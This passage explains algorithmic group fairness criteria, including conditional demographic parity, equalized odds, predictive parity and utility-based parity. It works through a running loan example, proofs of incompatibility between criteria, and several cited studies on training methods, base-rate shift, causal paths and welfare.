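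Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues also tried the measure on three standard data sets covering criminal reoffending, income and law students. They trained classifiers under fairness constraints, and the method performed differently on each data set. They concluded that a system's legality depends on the case and the justification offered.

### Scores, many-valued features and FairBiT

The loan example has only two levels of income, but a real bank would have a figure for each applicant, along with credit history and other data, and would compute a score before making a decision. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* extends the criterion to scores by requiring the whole distribution of scores to be the same in both groups at every value of L. This is the conditional counterpart of strong demographic parity.

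The scores can be continuous, but L must have discrete levels, because an auditor needs several people at each one. A continuous feature such as income must therefore be divided into bands, and their width can change the result of the audit. If a band is wide, one group may have higher incomes than the other within it, and a lender that treats equal incomes equally will then seem to discriminate. If a band is narrow, it may contain too few people for a reliable comparison.

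An auditor then needs one number for the total disparity. The researchers first measure the distance D(l) between the two groups' score distributions at each level l. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move one group's scores to reproduce the other's distribution. In its simplest form this equals ABCC, the area between the cumulative curves. They then combine the levels:

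CDD = (Σₗ Q(l) × D(l)ᵖ)^(1/p).

Q(l) is the weight of level l. It can be the same for every level, proportional to the number of people at that level, or the average of the two groups' shares at that level. With p = 1, the measure is a weighted average of the distances. For yes-or-no decisions, each distance is the size of the gap in selection rates, so the bank's original decisions have a disparity of 15 points whatever the weights. The disparity for the six Berkeley departments is 6.4 points if they are weighted by number of applicants. That is more than the four-point lead for women because gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel.

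FairLeap, one of the paper's two training methods, adds this measure as a penalty. Training minimises the average prediction error plus λ times the disparity, and the user chooses λ according to how much accuracy they will give up. FairBiT, the other method, uses a penalty from the mathematics of optimal transport, which can be pictured as pairing members of one group with members of the other. Any difference in score within a pair adds to the pairing's total, and any difference in L adds much more, by an amount controlled by a constant C. The pairing with the lowest total therefore matches people with the same L wherever possible.

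In the loan example it cannot do so for everyone, a difficulty that affects FairBiT but not FairLeap. Group 1 has twice as many high-income applicants as group 2, so 30% of the pairs must join a high-income person from group 1 with a low-income person from group 2. Now take the policy that approves 75% and 25% in both groups. It satisfies conditional parity perfectly, but those mismatched pairs still contribute 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the penalty, which is exactly the gap between the overall approval rates. When L is distributed differently in the two groups, then, FairBiT also pushes a model some way towards ordinary demographic parity. (The paper's formal definition of the underlying measure makes the cost of a mismatch infinite, so in this example the disparity would be infinite for every possible policy.)

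The researchers tested both methods on four data sets. For the Adult census data and a survey of drug use, the task was to sort people into classes. For data on law students and on crime in American communities, it was to predict a number. They trained small neural networks, averaged ten runs for each setting, and compared the results with several alternatives:

- A network that used only L satisfied conditional parity completely but predicted badly.
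- A method that repairs the data before training predicted about as well as an unconstrained network but did not enforce conditional parity.
- A penalty for ordinary demographic parity often came close to the new methods in the classification tasks. In the numerical tasks it reduced conditional disparity at a higher cost in accuracy.
- The leading earlier method for conditional parity, which Xu and colleagues published in 2020, was among the best only for law students and only on one of the two measures. Its penalty can be small even when the disparity is large.

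On the fairness measure it trains on, FairBiT reached the Pareto frontier on all four data sets, meaning that at some settings no other method was both more accurate and fairer. On the other measure, the version of FairLeap that trains on it also reached the frontier on all four. Each method thus had an advantage on the measure it trains on, though both also did well on the other's. Unlike the method of Xu and colleagues, neither requires an applicant's group after training, which makes them easier to use where the law forbids lenders to consider it.

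### Who decides which features are relevant

The verdict often depends on the choice of L, the set of features treated as relevant, and better measures do not help with that choice. If a bank approves 75% of high-income and 25% of low-income applicants in both groups, and the share of applicants with high incomes is 30 points larger in one group, the gap in approval rates is 15 points when no feature is treated as relevant and zero when income is. A bank that audits itself chooses L, and it has the most to gain from including many features.

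Some features are themselves products of discrimination. If employers have underpaid the members of group 2 for years, an audit that conditions on income will miss the effect of that underpayment. Bickel and his co-authors saw the same problem at Berkeley. They thought the admissions committees had been fair on the whole, but that socialisation and earlier education had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

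A bank can answer that it did not set anyone's wages, and that an underpaid applicant really does have less money to repay a loan. This partly defends the bank's own conduct, but the defence fails when the decision-maker produced the feature. Suppose the two rows in the loan table were a standard loan and a restricted loan with a low approval rate, instead of high and low incomes, and the bank's staff had steered group 2 towards the restricted loan. The numbers could be the same as for income, with the bank approving 75% of applications for the standard loan and 25% for the restricted loan in both groups, and an audit that conditioned on the type of loan would find no disparity.

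No calculation on the table can distinguish these two cases, because they differ only in how the applicants came to be in each row. A common rule in causal inference is not to condition on anything that the cause under study affects. This rules out conditioning on the type of loan if the question is how the bank treats the two groups. Whether it also rules out income depends on whether the question is about the bank alone or the whole chain of decisions that led to the application, and the parties disagree about which question to ask.

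A long list of features causes a different problem by making conditional parity too easy to satisfy. Any rule that uses only features in L satisfies it. A bank that decided only by postcode would pass an audit that counted postcode as relevant, even in a city where the two groups live in separate districts. Long lists also leave few people to compare, just as combinations of protected attributes do. With twenty yes-or-no features, hardly any of 2,000 applicants would share all twenty with a member of the other group. The criterion applies only to values of L that occur in both groups, so if there are almost no such values, almost any rule would pass. More applicants would not necessarily help, since many features together can come close to identifying a person's group.

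*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* considers the extreme case, which conditions on every permissible trait. Two people with the same permissible traits must then receive the same decision whatever their group, so the criterion amounts to a ban on using group membership. The article describes this as a weakness because the ban does not necessarily eliminate discrimination and can sometimes make it worse.

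Conditional parity can rule out the use of group membership when L contains many features, but may require it when L contains few. Suppose the bank also considers credit history, which is not in L, and high-income applicants in group 2 have poorer histories than those in group 1. A single threshold would then produce different approval rates for high-income applicants in the two groups, and the bank might have to set a separate threshold for each group to equalise them.

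Some critics argue that conditional demographic parity is either unnecessary or makes models less accurate. If group membership doesn't help predict repayment once a model has the permitted features, an accurate model won't use it anyway, and if it does help, the constraint reduces accuracy. But real models are not perfectly accurate, and lenders have in the past given race more weight than its predictive value could justify. An outsider can also check that an opaque system has equal approval rates at each income much more easily than they can prove that its predictions are as good as possible. This reply is convincing when L is short, but when L is long, passing the check means very little, even though the check is still easy to do.

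Custom is an unreliable guide to which features count as relevant. Few people object when a bank asks about income, but American lenders once treated neighbourhood as an ordinary criterion too. Wachter and colleagues would have courts decide case by case, because they think developers lack the democratic legitimacy to decide by default. Under European law, as Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues describe it, the party that relies on a requirement must show that it serves a legitimate aim and that no less harmful means would achieve that aim. A bank that uses income would need evidence that income predicts repayment, and that an alternative, such as a record of paying rent on time, would not serve the same purpose with a smaller gap between the groups.

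That test constrains L far more than a user's own judgement does, but it applies only after somebody brings a case, and there is little European case law on indirect discrimination. Meanwhile, an auditor can report the gap without conditioning, then again as each feature is added to L. For the bank with equal rates at each income, the gap would be 15 points at first and zero once income is added, so anyone who thinks the bank is unfair would know to dispute the use of income.

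## Equal sensitivity and equal predictive value, and their conflict with equal rates

An auditor can also compare people with the same outcome instead of the same income. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two criteria of this kind. Equal opportunity requires the bank to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group:

P(D=1|Y=1, G=1) = P(D=1|Y=1, G=2).

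Equalized odds requires this and also the same approval rate among future defaulters:

P(D=1|Y=0, G=1) = P(D=1|Y=0, G=2).

Predictive parity swaps D and Y. It compares how often approved applicants repay:

P(Y=1|D=1, G=1) = P(Y=1|D=1, G=2).

*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* explains that equal predictive value in hiring requires the men an employer hires to be as likely to be skilled as the women it hires. Sufficiency is a stronger criterion that, in lending, also requires the share of refused applicants who would have repaid to be the same in each group.

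The bank's decisions in the loan example satisfy demographic parity but none of these criteria.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Sensitivity | 450 of 600 (75%) | 360 of 450 (80%) |
| False positive rate | 50 of 400 (12.5%) | 140 of 550 (25.5%) |
| Predictive value | 450 of 500 (90%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |
| Refused applicants who would repay | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

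### Who has a complaint

Under equal opportunity, the creditworthy applicants in group 1 have a complaint, because the bank refuses one in four of them, compared with one in five creditworthy applicants in group 2.

Equalized odds also compares approval rates for future defaulters, whom the bank approves twice as often in group 2. It is less clear who loses from this. Defaulters get the money, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that a loan they cannot repay may hurt their credit score. In pretrial detention, the victims are easier to identify, because a false positive is someone the court detains who would not have been arrested again.

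Group 1 has a less direct complaint under predictive parity. Its approved applicants repay more often than group 2's, and more of its refused applicants would have repaid, which suggests that the bank demanded more of group 1. Mitchell and colleagues associate predictive parity with the decision-maker, who knows the prediction but not yet the outcome and wants an approval to mean the same thing in every group. They associate equalized odds with the people being judged, who want to be treated like others who would behave the same way.

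Neither kind of gap proves that the bank used a double standard. Suppose every approved applicant in group 1 had a 90% chance of repaying and every approved applicant in group 2 had a 72% chance. A bank that approved everyone above 70%, whatever their group, would then have the predictive values in the table. Its scores could also be calibrated within each group, meaning that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% repayment rate in both. The loan example does include separate evidence of a double standard, since group 1's approval rate is 15 points lower at each income.

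False positive rates have a similar weakness because they depend on how risk is distributed within a group, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) stresses. If another 200 people from group 2 applied with no prospect of repaying, and the bank refused them all, group 2's false positive rate would fall from 25.5% to 18.7%, though nothing would change for the original applicants. The paper also shows that worse predictions for a group can sometimes lower its false positive rate. In its pretrial example, the court then detains Black defendants by chance rather than because they are the riskiest.

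According to Hardt and colleagues, a practical advantage of equalized odds is that it gives decision-makers a reason to collect data that predict well for everyone, because a model that is accurate only for the majority will fail the criterion.

### One equation for three rates

Selection rate, sensitivity and predictive value are linked because the same people, those who are approved and would repay, appear in two of them. As a share of the whole group, these people equal sensitivity times the base rate. They also equal predictive value times the selection rate. Therefore

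predictive value = sensitivity × base rate ÷ selection rate.

This gives 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90 for group 1 and 0.80 × 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.72 for group 2, as in the table.

Equal selection rates cancel out when one group's predictive value is divided by the other's. If the groups also have equal sensitivity, their predictive values must be in the ratio of their base rates, 60 to 45. If they have equal predictive value instead, their sensitivities must be in the opposite ratio, 45 to 60. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity can therefore all hold only if the base rates are equal or the bank approves no creditworthy applicants.

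The simplest example of the conflict is a perfect classifier, for which D always equals Y. It selects each group at its base rate, so it violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ, even though it satisfies equalized odds and sufficiency. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in demographic parity because, they argue, decisions that match what people actually do can hardly be discriminatory. Their argument assumes that Y is free of bias.

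### Why equal rates rule out equalized odds

Let p₁ and p₂ be the base rates of the two groups. Suppose equalized odds holds, so that both groups have the same sensitivity t and false positive rate f.

1. Every approved applicant would either repay or default, so a group's selection rate is p × t + (1 − p) × f.
2. Demographic parity then requires p₁t + (1 − p₁)f = p₂t + (1 − p₂)f.
3. Moving everything to one side gives (p₁ − p₂)(t − f) = 0.
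4. A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so either p₁ = p₂ or t = f.

If t = f, the bank approves future defaulters as often as people who would repay, so D carries no information about Y. If instead the sensitivity t is 80% and the false positive rate f is 20% in both groups, the selection rates are 56% and 47%. The 9-point gap is the difference in repayment rates, 0.15, multiplied by t − f, which is 0.6.

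The proof works only when Y is binary, because with three or more possible outcomes, differences between the groups can cancel, as they can with three income levels.

### Why equal rates rule out sufficiency

Now suppose sufficiency holds instead, so both groups have the same predictive value v, and the same share w of each group's refused applicants would repay.

1. Everyone who would repay is either approved or refused, so a group with selection rate r has a base rate of r × v + (1 − r) × w.
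2. Under demographic parity, r is also the same in both groups.
3. Every term is then equal, so the base rates are equal.

In this case, the bank could not resolve the conflict by approving people at random, because 60% of those approved in group 1 would repay, compared with 45% in group 2.

The original decisions satisfy the equation in step 1 but not sufficiency. For group 1, 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60. For group 2, 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.45. Since the selection rates are equal and the base rates differ, v, w or both must differ between the groups.

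### What the bank can still combine

Equal opportunity and predictive parity each constrain only one rate, so a policy can satisfy either one together with demographic parity. The table below lists several policies that are arithmetically possible with the same 2,000 applicants, with group 1 first in each cell.

| Policy | Selection rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
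| Original decisions | 50%, 50% | 75%, 80% | 12.5%, 25.5% | 90%, 72% |
| Equal rates and equal opportunity | 50%, 50% | 80%, 80% | 5%, 25.5% | 96%, 72% |
| Equal rates and predictive parity | 50%, 50% | 67%, 89% | 25%, 18% | 80%, 80% |
| Equal opportunity and predictive parity | 60%, 45% | 80%, 80% | 30%, 16% | 80%, 80% |
| Equalized odds | 56%, 47% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 86%, 77% |

To combine equal rates with equal opportunity, the bank only has to replace 30 future defaulters in group 1 with 30 creditworthy applicants, but this moves the false positive rates further apart, to 5% and 25.5%. Whenever a classifier better than a lottery satisfies both criteria, the group with the lower base rate has the higher false positive rate. In that group, the bank must make the same number of loans with fewer creditworthy applicants to choose from, so it lends to more people who will default.

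Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, point out that equal opportunity can also coexist with predictive parity. Here too the false positive rates have to differ, as an identity from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, makes clear:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × sensitivity.

If sensitivity and predictive value are equal across groups, the false positive rates are proportional to p ÷ (1 − p), the odds of repaying. These odds are 1.5 in group 1 and 0.82 in group 2, which is why the false positive rates in the table are 30% and 16%. So when base rates differ, predictive parity also conflicts with equalized odds. This conflict is central to the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The exception is a classifier with no false positives. A bank that approved 60% of the creditworthy people in each group and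 nobody else would satisfy both criteria.

A bank can't just choose a row from the table, because it doesn't know who will repay. How closely it can match a row depends on how well its data predict repayment in each group.

### A Dutch warning about base rates

In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, three researchers at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre turn the conflict with equalized odds into a picture. They plot false positive rates on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical. If a group has base rate p and selection rate q, its point must lie on the line

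sensitivity = q/p − [(1 − p)/p] × false positive rate.

Groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes. If the groups have the same q, their lines cross only where the true positive rate and false positive rate both equal q, on the diagonal that represents random guessing. In the loan example, both rates are 50% at that point.

The researchers illustrate this with a bank that preselects mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. One classifier selects 30% of each group and has a sensitivity of 70% in both, but its false positive rate is 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young ones. A second classifier has a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, but it selects 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young ones. An auditor who looked only at selection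 rates would pass the first classifier and fail the second, although only the second satisfies equalized odds.

The mathematical result was already known, so the 2026 paper's main contribution is its warning to auditors. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends a test equivalent to demographic parity for profiling systems that select people for investigation, and the researchers want auditors to check first whether base rates differ. This is sound advice but often hard to follow, because an agency usually learns the true outcome only for the people it investigates. The researchers also conclude that anyone who needs both criteria despite unequal base rates must select at random. For most purposes, giving up one of the criteria is better.

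### Splitting the gaps into shared parts

The proofs cover only exact equality, and real systems have gaps of various sizes. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, measure the gaps with mutual information, the average amount that learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Their three gaps are

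- I(G;D) for demographic parity
- I(G;D|Y) for equalized odds
- I(G;Y|D) for sufficiency, which they call predictive parity.

They split these gaps into four parts, none of which can be negative, and illustrate each part with an employer.

| Where the information about group is | Gaps that include it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the decisions | Demographic parity, equalized odds | Both groups are equally qualified, but the employer hires everyone from one and nobody from the other |
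| In both decisions and outcomes | Demographic parity | The employer predicts perfectly, and the groups' base rates differ |
| Only in the two combined | Equalized odds, sufficiency | Half of each group is qualified, and the employer hires the qualified half of one and the unqualified half of the other |
| Only in the outcomes | Sufficiency | The employer hires by lottery, and the groups' base rates differ |

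The information about group membership found in both decisions and outcomes, plus the information found only in outcomes, adds up to I(G;Y). This total depends on base rates and group sizes, so changing the classifier cannot reduce it, only shift it between the demographic parity gap and the sufficiency gap. If equalized odds holds exactly, those two gaps add up to I(G;Y), so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

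In the loan example, I(G;Y) is 0.016 bits. The gap is zero for demographic parity, 0.010 for equalized odds and 0.027 for sufficiency. Apart from rounding, the last two gaps differ by I(G;Y), as they must whenever selection rates are equal.

Hamman and Dutta also trained neural networks on the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute, and penalized different combinations of the gaps for demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency. I(G;Y) was 0.037 bits throughout. With all three penalties, the gaps for demographic parity and equalized odds fell to 0.000 and the gap for sufficiency was 0.037. That network was probably almost useless, because when base rates differ between groups, a yes-or-no classifier that meets both demographic parity and equalized odds carries no information about the outcome.

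### Improving two criteria at once

Two criteria that cannot both hold exactly may still improve together. Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, trained logistic regression models on three standard data sets, covering credit, income and rearrest. Penalizing unequal selection rates also reduced the equalized odds gap, and penalizing that gap also made selection rates more equal. Equalized odds and sufficiency did not improve together, except on the German credit data, where penalizing violations of sufficiency seemed to reduce the equalized odds gap too.

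Hertweck and Räz explain the results by writing the gap for equalized odds as a sum that includes the gap for demographic parity, which the sum for sufficiency does not include. But a lottery also satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, so improving both is worthwhile only if the predictions remain useful. They also caution that a better score on these measures does not mean a system has become fairer.

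Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Beyond Impossibility* that equalized odds and sufficiency can both nearly hold only if the classifier is nearly always right, the classifier is nearly always wrong, or the base rates are nearly equal. For less accurate classifiers, they propose a penalty on the larger of the two violations. This achieved better trade-offs than existing methods on their four data sets.

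### When base rates change after deployment

A system that meets a criterion at first may not meet it later. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens when base rates change by different amounts in different groups. They assume that the distribution of features among people with the same group and outcome stays the same. For example, a larger share of applicants in group 2 might be creditworthy than before, but the features of those creditworthy applicants would have the same distribution.

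Under this assumption, a fixed classifier keeps its sensitivity and false positive rate in each group, so if it satisfied equal opportunity or equalized odds at the start, it still does. Its selection rates and predictive values depend on the base rate, so they can change when the base rate does.

Suppose more jobs in group 2's district raise the group's base rate from 45% to 55%, and the bank changes nothing. Group 2's selection rate rises to 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.255, or about 55.5%, while group 1's stays at 50%, so demographic parity no longer holds. Group 2's predictive value rises from 72% to 79%, so the gap in predictive value shrinks.

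Each percentage point added to a group's base rate raises its selection rate by sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which is 0.625 points in group 1 and 0.545 in group 2. Asiaee and Aryan prove that an informative classifier can keep demographic parity after base rates change only if both groups' selection rates change by exactly the same amount. Parity can therefore break even when the base rates change equally. If both rose by 10 points, the selection rates would be 56.3% in group 1 and 55.5% in group 2.

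In simulations, the gap for equalized odds stayed at about 0.03 however much base rates changed, while the gap in selection rates grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. The researchers built these changes to satisfy their assumption, so the results confirm the algebra but provide little evidence of how often real changes satisfy that assumption. A recession could also alter which features distinguish people who repay from people who default, and error rates would then change too.

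To restore demographic parity, their method estimates the new base rates from applications whose outcomes are still unknown, then resets the threshold for each group. In one simulation, this reduced the gap in selection rates from 0.106 to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by about 2%. But it increased the equalized odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15, whereas Hertweck and Räz found that both criteria improved together. If a classifier already comes close to equalized odds, equalizing selection rates can improve it only slightly on that criterion and can make it much worse.

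### Which causal paths are allowed

All of these criteria depend on how closely group and outcome are related, but not on why. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, argue that the reasons can connect demographic parity with predictive parity. They distinguish three ways in which a protected attribute can be related to a prediction:

- directly, if the prediction uses the attribute itself
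- indirectly, through features that the attribute influences, such as income
- spuriously, through features such as age that differ between the groups but are not effects of the attribute.

For each path, somebody has to decide whether "business necessity", a term from American discrimination law, permits it. A forbidden path must contribute nothing to the difference in predictions between groups. A permitted path must contribute exactly as much to that difference as it does to the difference in real outcomes. Forbidding every path leads to demographic parity, permitting every path leads to predictive parity, and permitting only some gives a criterion in between.

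In the loan example, the whole 15-point difference in repayment comes through income. The predictions for the two groups must have the same average if that path is forbidden, and averages that differ by 15 points if it is permitted.

The causal test is stricter than conditional demographic parity. A bank that approves 90% of high-income and 10% of low-income applicants in both groups satisfies conditional parity. If the share of applicants with high incomes differs by 30 points between the groups, their selection rates differ by 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 points. These decisions exaggerate the difference in repayment, so they fail the causal test even if income is a permitted factor. Approving 75% of high-income and 25% of low-income applicants would reduce the gap to 15 points and pass the test.

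The correspondence with predictive parity works well for accurate scores but can fail for yes-or-no decisions. A score of 0.8 for high incomes and 0.3 for low incomes satisfies both predictive parity and the causal test. If the bank then approves everyone with a high income and nobody else, its predictive value is 80% in both groups, but the decisions fail the causal test because the approval rates differ by 30 points, twice the difference in repayment. The 75% and 25% policy passes the causal test, but its predictive values are 71% in one group and 58% in the other.

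The proofs of incompatibility still hold. Plečko and Bareinboim replace the choice between two criteria with a choice of which causal paths to permit, which they expect law and social consensus to settle. People who disagree about whether income is a relevant feature will also disagree about which paths to permit. The calculation also requires a correct causal diagram without hidden common causes, which an auditor cannot fully verify from the data.

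They tested the method on COMPAS predictions for defendants in Broward County, Florida. They supposed that a court had permitted differences due to age and sex but forbidden direct effects of race and indirect effects through criminal history and the current charge. The predictions showed both forbidden effects. Race had a direct effect of about 6 percentage points on the predictions but close to zero on recorded reoffending. Its indirect effect was 7.7 points on the predictions and 5.1 on reoffending.

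The researchers then built their own predictors with different sets of permitted paths. When they permitted none, the gap in average predictions was smallest and the gap in predictive parity was largest. Permitting both the indirect and the spurious paths reversed this pattern and made the predictions more accurate.

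## Utility-based parity: equal benefit across groups

None of the criteria so far measures how much a decision helps or harms the person who receives it. A loan can pay for a house or a business, but a borrower who defaults ends up in debt and finds it harder to borrow again. Demographic parity counts a loan as one approval whether it helps or harms the borrower.

Utility-based parity compares benefits instead. Let U be what a decision is worth to the person who receives it, with harms counted as negative. The criterion requires the average of U, written E[U|G], to be the same in each group:

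E[U|G=1] = E[U|G=2].

A conditional form compares only people with equal claims to benefit:

E[U|J=j, G=1] = E[U|J=j, G=2].

J is a feature, such as need or effort, that gives people different claims. In lending, J might be Y if only people who would repay (Y=1) have a claim to a loan. The equation then has to hold for Y=1 but need not hold for Y=0.

Suppose a repaid loan is worth +1 to the borrower, a default −1 and a refusal 0. In the loan example, the average benefit is (450 − 50) ÷ 1,000 = 0.40 in group 1 and (360 − 140) ÷ 1,000 = 0.22 in group 2. The bank makes 500 loans to each group, but group 2 benefits little more than half as much.

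Under conditional demographic parity, group 1 was disadvantaged because its approval rate was 15 points lower at each income. The pattern of benefits at each income looks quite different.

| Income | Average benefit in group 1 | Average benefit in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Low | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| All | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Group 2 benefits little from its higher approval rates because so many of its borrowers default, including 105 of the 245 with low incomes. Most of the overall gap arises because group 1 has more high-income applicants, who benefit far more than low-income applicants in either group.

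### When equal rates mean equal benefit

The value of −1 for a default is arbitrary. If a default is worth −c, the average benefit is 0.45 − 0.05c in group 1 and 0.36 − 0.14c in group 2. These are equal only when c = −1, meaning a default is worth +1 to the borrower, the same as a repaid loan. For any larger c, group 2 is worse off.

Other banks with equal selection rates face the same problem. If both groups have selection rate r, and their predictive values are v₁ and v₂, then

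E[U|G=1] − E[U|G=2] = r × (1 + c) × (v₁ − v₂).

For the original decisions and c = 1, this is 0.5 × 2 × 0.18 = 0.18. A bank that lends at equal rates therefore provides equal benefits only if approval is worth the same to everyone or approved applicants repay equally often in both groups.

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* proves that demographic parity is a special case of utility-based parity. Suppose approval is worth a and refusal is worth b, whatever the person's group or outcome. A group's average benefit is then b + (a − b) × selection rate, so if a and b differ, groups have equal average benefits exactly when their selection rates are equal. The assumption is plausible for a cash grant, which is worth about the same whatever happens next, but much less so for a loan.

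If every refusal has a utility of 0, selection rates and predictive values are enough to test for utility-based parity, so selective labels are not a problem. They become a problem if refusing a creditworthy applicant counts as a harm.

Averages also hide how benefits are spread within a group. If the bank approved 220 creditworthy people from group 2 and nobody else, the average benefit would still be 0.22, but no borrower would default. Blandin and Kash (2023), in *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, mainly use a different version, "Utility Demographic Parity", which compares the share of each group whose benefit reaches a threshold τ:

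P(U ≥ τ|G=1) = P(U ≥ τ|G=2).

With τ = 1, the shares are 45% and 36%. With τ = 0, which counts everyone the decision does not harm, they are 95% and 86%. A few people with extreme gains or losses affect these shares less than they affect an average, but someone has to choose τ.

### Four choices behind a criterion

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* divides the definition of a group fairness criterion into four choices:

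- the utility, which measures benefits and harms
- the relevant groups to compare
- the claim differentiator, J
- the pattern of justice, which determines what distribution of benefits is just.

If the pattern is equality and the utilities are the same for every group, the familiar criteria follow from the other choices.

| Criterion | People compared | What a person's benefit must depend on |
|---|---|---|
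| Demographic parity | Everyone | Only the decision |
| Conditional demographic parity | People with the same L | Only the decision |
| Equal opportunity | People with Y=1 | The decision |
| Equalized odds | People with the same Y | The decision, for each value of Y |
| Predictive parity | People with D=1 | The outcome |

For example, the average benefit among people who would repay is the value of a refusal, plus sensitivity times the extra value of an approval. Equal benefits for these people therefore require equal sensitivity. (One sentence in the paper values both decisions at 1 in this case. That must be a slip, because the decision would then make no difference.)

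Equal opportunity does not account for what loans do to people who default. Predictive parity compares only approved applicants, so the bank's decision determines who has a claim to equal benefit. That is hard to defend as a view of what people deserve, even if predictive parity is useful for detecting double standards.

The framework also allows patterns other than equality. Maximin, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous, chooses the policy under which the worst-off group does best. Prioritarianism maximises total benefit after multiplying the worst-off group's benefit by some k greater than 1. Sufficientarianism requires every group to reach a minimum. These patterns can favour different policies. The options from the previous section illustrate this when a repaid loan is worth +1 and a default −1.

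| Policy | Average benefit in group 1 | Average benefit in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Equal rates and equal opportunity | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Equal rates and predictive parity | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Equal opportunity and predictive parity | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Equalized odds | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Equality and maximin both favour the third policy. Prioritarianism favours the second if k is below 2 and the third if k is above 2. With a minimum of 0.25, the last three policies are acceptable.

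Equality and maximin rank policies differently if the bank has a perfect classifier, which gives the two groups average benefits of 0.60 and 0.45. Under maximin, the perfect classifier is better than every policy in the table. Equality still ranks the policy that gives each group 0.30 higher, although both groups would be worse off. Philosophers call this problem with equality the levelling-down objection.

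Equal selection rates can also level down, achieving equality by making some people worse off. In the paper's medical example, a new drug cures cancer but has serious side effects for some patients. Harm is measured in disability-adjusted life years, each equivalent to losing one year of full health. A patient loses 0.4 without the drug, 0.8 with the drug if side effects occur, and nothing if they don't. Treatment is worthwhile only for patients with a better than even chance of avoiding side effects, and the hospital treats exactly those patients.

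Patients from a minority are more likely to have side effects, so the hospital treats a smaller share of them. To equalise the rates, it would have to treat minority patients whom treatment is expected to harm, refuse majority patients whom it is expected to help, or both. This result depends on the hospital's threshold. If high costs led the hospital to treat only patients with at least a 70% chance of a good outcome, treating more minority patients would help those with chances between 50% and 70%.

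Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, add two more choices: how to measure the decision-maker's own utility, and how much of it to give up for fairness. They apply the framework to German credit data with these values for the applicant:

- a repaid loan: +10
- a default: −5
- refusal of someone who would have repaid: −1
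- refusal of someone who would have defaulted: 0.

In their scenario, the applicants' representatives decide to compare men with women, count only people who would repay, and use maximin. Most of the best available trade-offs between profit and fairness lose the bank money, but a few combine a high fairness score with a profit.

If only people who would repay are counted, the −5 for a default has no effect, and a group's average benefit is 11 × sensitivity − 1. A bank can then get the highest possible fairness score by approving everyone, including those who will default. The choice of J can also reverse which group is worse off. In the loan example, with the same benefit values, group 2 is worse off when all applicants are counted (2.81 versus 4.10), but group 1 is worse off when only those who would repay are counted (7.25 versus 7.80).

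### A welfare test for equal rates

Benefits can also help to test demographic parity itself. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, investigate whether a policy that maximises social welfare would select groups at equal rates. They measure welfare with alpha fairness, a family of formulas that balance total benefit against equality. If person i ends up with utility uᵢ, welfare is

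W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) ÷ (1 − α),

or the sum of the logarithms of uᵢ if α = 1. With α = 0, welfare is simply total utility. A larger α gives more weight to people who have little, and as α grows without limit, the result approaches maximin. The case α = 1, called proportional fairness or the Nash bargaining solution, is a common benchmark.

Suppose a bank can make one more loan. Ann has a utility of 4 and would gain 2, while Ben has a utility of 1 and would gain 1. With α = 0, Ann should get the loan. With α = 1, lending to Ann adds log(6/4) = 0.41 to welfare and lending to Ben adds log(2/1) = 0.69, so Ben should get it. Chen and colleagues prove that the best way to select m people is to choose those whose selection would add the most to welfare.

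One analysis compares a protected group with a group that starts with higher utility. Within each group, the benefits of selection are spread evenly over a range.

| Scenario | Benefit in the protected group | Benefit in the other group | Possible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Job interviews, if protected applicants have less obvious qualifications |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 | University places, if some protected applicants are talented but poor |
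| 3 | −0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | Mortgages, if default leads to eviction |

In scenario 1, if the system selects 60% of all people, the best policy has equal selection rates when α = 0.833. Scenario 2 needs a smaller α because some protected people gain more than anyone else, which counts even in a simple total of gains. In both scenarios, equal rates usually correspond to an α below 1. Proportional fairness (α = 1) would therefore select the protected group at a higher rate than the other group, so by this test demographic parity often does too little for the protected group.

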